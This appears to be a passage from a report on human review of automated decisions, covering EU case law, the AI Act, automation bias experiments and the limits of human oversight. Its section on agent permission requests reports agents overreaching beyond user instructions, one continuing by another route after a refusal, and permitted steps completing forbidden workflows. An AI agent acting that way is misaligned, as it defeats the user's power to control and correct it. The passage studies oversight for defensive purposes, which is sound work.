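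In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. They also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The rules on automated decisions would then not require the scoring agency to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally doesn't have the information to explain it. The judges added that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

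Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as one in which the lender's employee looked only at the score. But the CJEU's reasoning concerns the score's weight in the outcome, so it would apply equally to a loan officer who read the whole application and still followed the score.

This makes the test easier to apply, since a court can count refusals more easily than it can reconstruct what a loan officer was thinking. But a high rate of agreement may mean that the officer is copying the score, or that the officer checked it and it is usually right. The EDPS describes a similar pattern at Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool for predicting reoffending. Its officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the decisions are automated and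 design their oversight accordingly. That is a sensible default because the organisation, which has the records, must then show otherwise.

### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge what the human reviewers had done. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud, and they had then lost their accounts and their income from the company. They wanted to know how Uber had concluded that they had committed fraud.

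Uber answered that people in its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, this failed to convince the judges because nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and so overturned the lower court on this point.

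The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which, unlike a driver in London, can show what somebody in Kraków did with the driver's file. BDK Advokati, a law firm, concludes from the case that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This reading fits the facts, although the judges' main complaint was that Uber had not shown what its reviewers did.

The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023) and rejected trade secrecy as a ground for withholding what they needed (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). In the case that BDK Advokati discusses, one of the four drivers did not succeed. Getting the others their information took further litigation, and in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to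 comply (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023).

In a later collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 because its software chooses which driver is offered each ride and sets the pay for it without human intervention, even of a symbolic kind. If a court accepted these allegations, Uber could hardly comply by having a person approve every fare, so it would have to change the system or find an exception that applies.

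### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches review from the design side. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it;
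- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues match most of the Article 14 list to their conditions. The duties to understand and interpret concern epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop require causal power and self-control. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the text. A reviewer like Dev, who understands the system fully and can overturn any of its decisions but chooses not to, would be difficult to fault under Article 14 alone. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A caseworker can interpret a score correctly without knowing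 that the software used somebody else's tax record.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the systems in its Annex I.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if she cannot in practice overturn its output. But a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a name on a rota or a training certificate. From the outside, a reviewer who has checked the output and agrees with it looks the same as one who has stopped checking.

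| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified, but a person must really take part in the decision | Not specified |
| SCHUFA judgment (2023) | Not specified | Formal authority is not enough if the lender draws strongly on the score | Not specified |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber (2023) | Competence, on BDK Advokati's reading; it counted against Uber that nobody had heard the drivers | Power to change the decision, on the same reading | No minimum, but the company must show that real reviews took place |
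| AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding of the system's limits and its output; awareness of automation bias | Ability to disregard, override, reverse or stop | No minimum |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence and training | Authority and support | No minimum |

The time column is the emptiest, even though a shortage of time can undo the other two. As Sterz and colleagues observe, a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available only for an instant is of little use. A single legal minimum would probably be a mistake, because tasks differ so much. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. An organisation could still be required to work out how long a competent person needs for its own cases and to staff the work accordingly.

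### Fifty denials a minute

Suppose a health insurer in an EU country uses software that compares the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer will pay. When the two don't match, the software proposes a denial. A doctor receives these proposals in batches of fifty. She can open any patient's file and approve payment instead, but in practice she signs each batch in about a minute, or about 1.2 seconds per patient.

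Much of the paperwork would look good, because the doctor is qualified and trained and has full authority. Even the formal account classes her review favorably, as an endpoint action, because she could turn any denial into a payment. But counting the possible outcomes does not show that she never actually chooses between them.

The doctor lacks epistemic access, one of the four conditions, because even a conscientious reviewer cannot open and read a file in 1.2 seconds. If a patient sued, the insurer would struggle for the same reason Uber did, because it would need examples of denials that the doctor had investigated. A court could also follow the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the software's proposal as the decision, since the proposal almost always leads to a denial.

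Even if the speed of these denials does no harm, that would only mean they don't need a reviewer, not that they had one. The insurer might argue that the speed is harmless because the software only compares codes, which takes no medical judgement. The patients have already had their treatment, and a clinic that entered the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. This argument has some merit, because a doctor who spent three minutes on every mismatched code would have less time for claims that need a doctor.

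If the insurer accepted that conclusion, it would have to defend the denials as automated, which would be difficult because diagnoses are health data. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases the insurer also needs suitable safeguards. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to keep the doctor's signature even if it adds nothing to the decision.

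### An award that a person must validate

A harder case arises when the reviewer has plenty of time. Suppose a homeowner and a builder disagree about the bill for a new roof and let an arbitration service settle it from documents alone. Software summarises both sides' claims and drafts an award with reasons, but the award binds nobody until a human arbitrator, who has no time limit, validates it.

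If "validate" means only that she may approve or reject the draft, she is a trivial monitor, even though no award can take effect without her. If she may also rewrite the award, she has the real final say. The homeowner and the builder would want to know which of these roles they had agreed to, but they can't tell from the word "validate".

They would also want to know what she reads. Suppose the homeowner sent a photograph of a leak, and the software's summary leaves it out. An arbitrator who reads only the summary and the draft can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but it may be consistent without the photograph. She has to read the original documents to notice the omission. If she reads all of them in every case, the service saves her much less time than its owners may have hoped.

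The order in which the arbitrator reads matters too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a machine's answer first anchor on it and pay more attention to whatever agrees with it. As a remedy, they mention letting reviewers form their own view before they see the output. The arbitrator could note who should win and roughly how much before opening the draft. The service would then also have a record of how often the draft changed her mind, which is better evidence of independent thought than her signatures.

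Chiodo and colleagues would presumably prefer the software to get her input before it drafts anything, for example on which facts are in dispute and how she reads the contract. This would put her judgement into the award, but it would also make it harder for the losing party to tell whose judgement had decided the case. That is a serious drawback in arbitration, where the parties agreed to be bound by somebody's decision. The better compromise may be a single review at the end, with access to every document and a duty to give reasons whether she agrees or disagrees.

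The award would probably pass all the legal tests in the table with these arrangements, but it might also pass without them, because an arbitrator who is qualified, has enough time and is free to change the result looks like a real reviewer on paper, regardless of what she reads.

### What a lawful review can still miss

The legal tests concern a reviewer's opportunity to find errors and set no standard for how many she finds. A caseworker could have training, the complete file, full authority and half an hour, and still sign a wrong refusal because the software's explanation was plausible and she was used to it being right.

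Checking everything may be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' experiences and preferences, so they do not show that these approaches catch more errors. A reviewer who concentrates on borderline cases would also pass over a confident grade that is badly wrong.

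Reviewers who check one decision at a time cannot address some faults, such as a pattern across hundreds of refusals or an unfair rule. These faults need other kinds of checking, and sometimes an appeal to somebody outside the office.

An organisation can measure how often a reviewer catches the errors that she could catch. Sterz and colleagues mention a proposal by Green, a critic of oversight policies, to require evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. Such evidence would show an organisation whether its reviewers can do the job, which it can't learn from job descriptions or training certificates.

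## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A caseworker who checks a good system agrees with it most of the time. Suppose the housing office's assistant gets 2% of requests wrong and she spends six minutes checking each one. In an eight-hour day she gets through 80 requests, and the assistant will have made a mistake on one or two of them, but she has to check all the others for mistakes too.

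### Why a mostly correct system is hard to watch

Her problem is usually called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on AI in hiring, quotes a definition that covers both omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not raise it, and commission errors, in which she follows wrong advice. It is an omission error if the assistant files the tenant's wet wall under routine damp and no caseworker opens the message. It is a commission error if the assistant recommends refusing an applicant whose pension it has counted twice and a caseworker signs. More careful reading can prevent the commission error but not the omission error, because nothing prompted anyone to read the tenant's message.

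Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983, long before current AI, and Gaube and colleagues cite her among the researchers who studied how people work with automation. The difficulty arises partly because reviewers lose practice. A caseworker who decides every application herself learns what a normal one looks like. Once software decides and she only checks, she gets less of this practice, but the office still relies on her to take over when the software can't handle a case.

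Time pressure makes this worse, and so do the extra work and risk of overruling the software. Like Dev in the earlier example, she may have to explain every refusal she overturns but none that she signs. If she approves a wrong decision, part of the blame falls on the software, but if she wrongly overrules it, all of the blame falls on her.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice badly misled radiologists, despite their training, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had only simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

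Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even this group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and radiologists might trust a better tool even more.

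Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of errors, not of scans. If the clinicians had made 20 errors without the AI and 11 with it, five of them through automation bias, the figure would still be 45.5% even though the AI had nearly halved their errors.

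People can also trust a system too little. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

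A third of the professionals decided without advice. The other 951 received advice, about half from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality and half from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

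The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither very often. Even when the model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

People can apparently ignore much of what a system recommends and still absorb its bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led its users to discriminate against women. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

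Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Their measurements support this only partly, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices no more with a model than without one. The professionals seem to have brought the same preferences to every condition, and the generic model added a bias of its own.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. A reviewer in that position has little reason to disagree with the software and, without feedback, no way to get better at judging when to do so.

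Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied racial bias among 528 people who screened résumés with a simulated AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from the AI. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. HRD reports that participants' choices came to resemble the AI's. The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals who knew about the bias, so the two experiments together make it hard to blame the problem on ignorance.

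Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight that such policies require. He proposes requiring agencies to justify the whole system publicly before they use it. Some people caught some errors in all these experiments, so it is more useful for an organisation to ask whether its reviewers catch enough errors to be worth having than whether they are reliable.

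### Whether the pair beats the machine alone

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, she spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, she corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that she and the system do better together than either would separately. A reviewer can be good at detecting errors and still make the result worse if she also changes decisions that were right.

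In experiments, people and AI working together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 measured effects from over 100 experiments and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average hides a difference between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than the people alone, but where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance. A plausible explanation is that someone who can do a task well can also tell when the AI has done it badly. An organisation has most reason to hand a task to software when the software does it better than the staff, which is also when a reviewer is most likely to make the results worse.

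Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI. In October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

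The first result is useful to a caseworker deciding whether to use an assistant. An office that already has the assistant and is deciding whether to add a caseworker needs a comparison with the assistant alone. The second result is closer to that, but its baseline is whichever of the two performs better, which is sometimes the person.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, and many experiments tested joint work rather than the review of finished decisions.

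Still, the two analyses suggest that a reviewer is likely to help when she can add information the assistant never had. When the tenant writes about "water in the wall near the light", for example, a caseworker can phone and ask whether the light still works. If she only reread the message, she would be repeating a task the assistant may do better than she does.

### Approving an agent's requests

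An AI agent that works on someone's computer often asks permission before it runs a command or sends a file. This makes the user a reviewer, a role they usually didn't choose.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The contrast suggests that people scrutinise an agent when they have something readable to review and can still easily change course. But people also reject plans because they would prefer different ones, so the 39% figure does not measure how often they catch errors.

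A high approval rate would be fine if nearly all requests were safe, so Anthropic had a research company plant dangerous ones. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

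Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at stake. More importantly, Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this test, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

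The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions in which users approved requests by hand contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Real sessions avoid the problem of artificial conditions, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

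Many users have stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

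*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. In such a case, a reviewer's correct refusal may not prevent anything.

Experienced users may be moving from approving each step an AI agent takes to monitoring it and intervening when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. More interruptions could mean that they had learned when to look, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

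Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who set rules in advance do better than people who answer request after request. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model reviewed the actions. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

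The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action did, and 14.5 points less than the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the agent made its request, and people then usually said yes. Of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a user can welcome an action she did not request. The group averaged 11 requests to answer rather than 18, so fewer interruptions did not make people more selective.

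In Yan's study, people approving every action did about 6 points better than the model, but the study had too few participants for that gap to mean much. In Anthropic's test, the automated check did far better than people. It is therefore too early to say whether people or machines are generally better at this job.

Whether a reviewer catches an error can depend heavily on what the approval request shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless one knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to object.

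Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
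| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. They did better with the linked display than with the plain log, but after statistical adjustment the difference was 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. The linked display did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Because half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers also had far more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one bad request in a hundred.

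### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

The volunteers who caught more unsafe requests also refused slightly more legitimate ones. Anyone deciding whether to add a reviewer has to consider both effects.

Let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Out of *N* decisions, the number that are wrong after her review is

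$$N\,[\,e(1-s) + f(1-e)\,]$$

Suppose the housing assistant makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 100. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she creates 294 new errors, for a total of 394, nearly twice as many as without her. Anyone who watched her would probably still think well of her work, since she finds half the errors and leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone.

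She reduces the number of errors only if she removes more than she creates, so *es* must be greater than *f*(1 − *e*). This gives

$$f < \frac{es}{1-e}$$

With these figures the limit is 0.01/0.98, or about 1.02%. She can afford to spoil roughly one correct decision in 98.

The limit becomes stricter as the software improves. If she still catches half of the errors, she can wrongly overturn up to 5.6% of correct decisions when the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.25% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. She may also find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors, which would reduce *s* and lower the limit further.

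This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of an error that the reviewer leaves in place and *C*ₒ the cost of a correct decision that she overturns. Her review is then worth having, before counting her time, if

$$f < \frac{es}{1-e}\cdot\frac{C_m}{C_o}$$

For the reviewer above, this means a missed error must do at least 2.94 times as much harm as a wrong override. Repairs could easily pass this test, because someone may get hurt if she leaves a wet electrical fitting at the bottom of the queue, whereas an inspector loses only an hour if she moves an ordinary damp patch to the top. Allocations of flats probably fail it, because a family she wrongly moves up takes the place of another family with a better claim. The office should therefore do this calculation separately for each kind of request, and may find that the same reviewer helps with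 one kind and does harm with another.

People who review an agent's requests can also refuse far more legitimate requests than they stop unsafe ones. Suppose Hossain and colleagues' volunteers kept the same accuracy when only 2% of 10,000 requests were unsafe. With the short description, they would stop 90 of the 200 unsafe requests and refuse about 820 legitimate ones. With the linked display, they would stop about 150 and refuse nearly 1,400. Either way, they would refuse about nine legitimate requests for every unsafe one they stopped. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe request would leak a company's accounts and the user can simply reconsider a refusal, but it would not be if each refusal halted an afternoon's work.

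At six minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases a month takes 1,000 hours, or a little over six full-time posts. The reviewers would catch 100 errors in that time, or one for every ten hours of work.

Choosing which cases to review can change the result more than hiring better reviewers. The office might, for example, select 1,000 requests that are in uncertain English or that the assistant handled with low confidence, and these might contain 100 of the 200 errors. The same reviewer, with the same accuracy, would correct 50 of these errors and spoil 27 good decisions. The office would end up with 177 errors instead of 200, for 100 hours of work. However, 100 errors would remain among the 9,000 requests that nobody reads, including any that the assistant made with high confidence.

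### Measuring and keeping competence

An office can't do these calculations until it knows how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they spoil good decisions.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often a reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. The office mixes decisions it knows are wrong in with real ones, counts how many the reviewer catches, and makes sure that none of the planted ones takes effect. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If she catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to 43% to 57%.

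Planted errors can also be too easy. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to check this, for software security in which AI models both write and test code. It compares how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often she misses errors planted independently:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the system's own errors}}{\text{miss rate on planted errors}}$$

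If the value is 1, the checker and the system fail independently. A value above 1 means the checker tends to miss what the system gets wrong, either because some cases are hard for everyone or because both learned from the same material.

When ρ is above 1, a test with planted errors overstates how many real errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the housing reviewer catches half of the planted errors and ρ is 1.5. She then misses 75% of the assistant's real errors and catches only 50 of 200. The share of correct decisions she can spoil before her review does more harm than good falls from 1.02% to 0.51%. To find ρ, the office needs to identify some of the assistant's real errors, for example by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing its answers. Ghanem proposes the ratio, with a protocol for testing it, and says that nobody has yet measured the central claim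 about AI models that build, defend and test the same software.

To measure how often a reviewer overturns correct decisions, someone has to check her overrides without knowing which decisions were hers and which were the software's. A reviewer who rejects everything would score well on a test containing only errors. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting legitimate approvals alongside unsafe ones.

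Override rates are much easier to collect, since most systems can log them, but they are a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose a housing assistant gets 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who overturned 2% of them at random would fix about four errors and create 196, yet her manager might take the matching rates as a sign of excellent judgement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people departed from the advice very often and earned no more than those without it. A sudden change in a reviewer's override rate is worth investigating, and a rate near zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign if the software is known to make mistakes, but the office can't tell from either one what went wrong.

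Review time has a similar weakness. A very short time can show that a review was impossible, as with the doctor who signed fifty denials in a minute, but a long review may be no more thorough than a short one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the linked display were about five seconds faster than people with the plain log, and they didn't approve more unsafe requests. How the reviewer uses the time is more informative. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. An office could record whether a reviewer opened the original documents before she signed, although if she knew this, she might open them without reading them.

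In unaided practice, reviewers regularly decide some cases without the software's answer. This might maintain their skills, and it gives the office a baseline for judging whether the software helps them. The case for it rests mostly on the reasoning that reviewers lose skills they stop practising. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention over time, and the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan each consisted of a single short task. An office that introduced unaided cases could produce some of the missing evidence by testing the same reviewers every few months.

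Training is often recommended, but evidence that it works is harder to find. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of review articles, found four that recommended some kind of education or training. The reviews generally offered such measures as advice rather than as summaries of tests. The survey does mention tests in the original research, including an experiment on "cognitive forcing", design features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The radiologists' results give some reason to expect expertise to help, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. Telling people about a system's faults may do less. The Joint Research Centre's participants who used the generic model were explicitly warned that it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair model.

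Anthropic's figures are the most direct evidence on workload limits. Testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session, which suggests that a reviewer should take a break well before her fiftieth request. However, the figures come from coding, and the study did not test whether a break restores attention. Shorter sessions alone would not have been enough, because even early on the testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

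## What ethicists can check, and the power they have had

Planted errors can show whether a caseworker notices that the housing assistant has counted a pension twice, but they can't settle whether the queue should favour the people who have waited longest or those in the worst conditions, because there is no established answer to check against. Organisations that want help with that question often turn to ethicists. Whether this helps tenants depends on how well ethicists judge such questions and whether anyone has to listen to them.

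### Four kinds of ethicist

People with "ethics" in their title can hold very different positions.

| Arrangement | What it sees | When people consult it | What follows if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house ethics team | Internal plans and data for many products | At set checkpoints, or when a product team asks | Managers decide; the team can appeal to more senior managers |
| Ethicist embedded in a design team | Everyday design choices for one product | Continuously, from the first sketches | The team may change small things at once; its leader decides the large ones |
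| Advisory board | What the company presents | At a few meetings a year | The company can go ahead; members can resign, or publish if their terms allow it |
| Board with a power to block | The proposal, and whatever it demands before approving | Before launch | The launch waits until the board agrees or the company changes the rules |

An embedded ethicist might hear an engineer say that the assistant will accept repair requests only in writing, and suggest a phone line the same afternoon. An outside board that meets four times a year would probably never learn that the question had come up. But the embedded ethicist also shares the team's deadlines and may come to want the launch as much as the team does, while outsiders can more easily keep their distance.

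### Whether some people judge values better than others

The argument for giving ethicists a part in verification has three steps:

1. Whether a system serves people is partly a question of values.
2. Some people reason better than others about such questions.
3. Those people should therefore take part in checking the system.

The first premise, which the housing queue illustrates, is hard to deny, but philosophers dispute the second. The argument also requires that an office can find the people who reason better and that those people are the ones who call themselves ethicists.

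Peter Singer defended the second premise in an article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about a problem full time, which most people can't. None of these advantages requires the philosopher to be a better person. Someone with this training might notice, for example, that the office justifies the order of its queue by need but counts only the needs that tenants manage to describe well in writing.

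Philosophers with the same training reach opposite conclusions. One may hold that each flat should go where it does the most good, another that a family who has waited six years has a claim that a newcomer lacks. David Archard is sceptical of moral expertise, but his *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) rejects the objection that such disagreement rules it out. Economists also disagree about a great deal and still know more about economics than most people.

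If two qualified ethicists would order the queue differently, whoever chooses the ethicist largely decides the order. The office could limit this effect by asking the ethicist to make the best case for each rule and identify the people it would hurt, rather than give a verdict.

Another objection is that there is no agreed test of moral skill. Archard rejects this as a reason for scepticism too, but it matters to anyone who has to hire an ethicist. Parts of the job can be tested. An examiner can check whether a candidate treats similar cases alike and notices affected people whom everyone else forgot. Ethicists also make factual predictions, such as that tenants who write poor English will give up if software answers them, and the office can later compare these with what happened. None of these checks can show whether an ethicist's final judgment between two tenants' claims is right.

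Archard's own reason for doubt is that moral philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people know and live by. A philosopher whose theory rests on those rules can't claim to know them better than everybody else. He allows that philosophers may have limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgements. But he thinks autonomy and democracy give other people reasons not to defer even to that, since reasoning well about a choice does not by itself entitle anyone to make it.

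For checking software, Singer and Archard are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both allow for a person who works out what a principle implies and finds where an organisation contradicts itself. That is a good reason to make the housing office hear an ethicist and answer her in writing, but a much weaker reason to accept her signature as proof that the assistant serves tenants.

### How medicine chooses its ethics advisers

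Medicine has lived with the missing test for decades and has dealt with it in two ways.

Research ethics committees approve or reject studies on human subjects. US federal rules require each committee to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Nobody may help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest, and the institution's managers can't approve a study that the committee has rejected. But no member has to pass an exam in moral reasoning, and the rules do more to give committees varied members and real power than to ensure that members are skilled. Researchers who run one study at several hospitals have long complained that committees demand different changes to the same plan.

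Clinical ethics consultants advise hospitals on hard cases, such as when a patient's family and doctors disagree about ending treatment. In the United States, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has certified them since 2018. Candidates need a degree and several hundred hours of experience, and must pass a multiple-choice exam. The exam can establish that a consultant knows the law on consent and the standard concepts, but not that her advice on a hard case is correct. Certification doesn't give her the power to make any decisions.

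A city could borrow from both. Certification might screen out ethicists who know nothing about the software or housing, and a mixed committee would limit the influence of any one member's opinions. The committee model fits software less well than medicine because a medical study has a written plan and a start date, whereas developers may change a ranking every week. Someone would have to define which changes are large enough to need approval.

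### Google's outside advisers and its own staff

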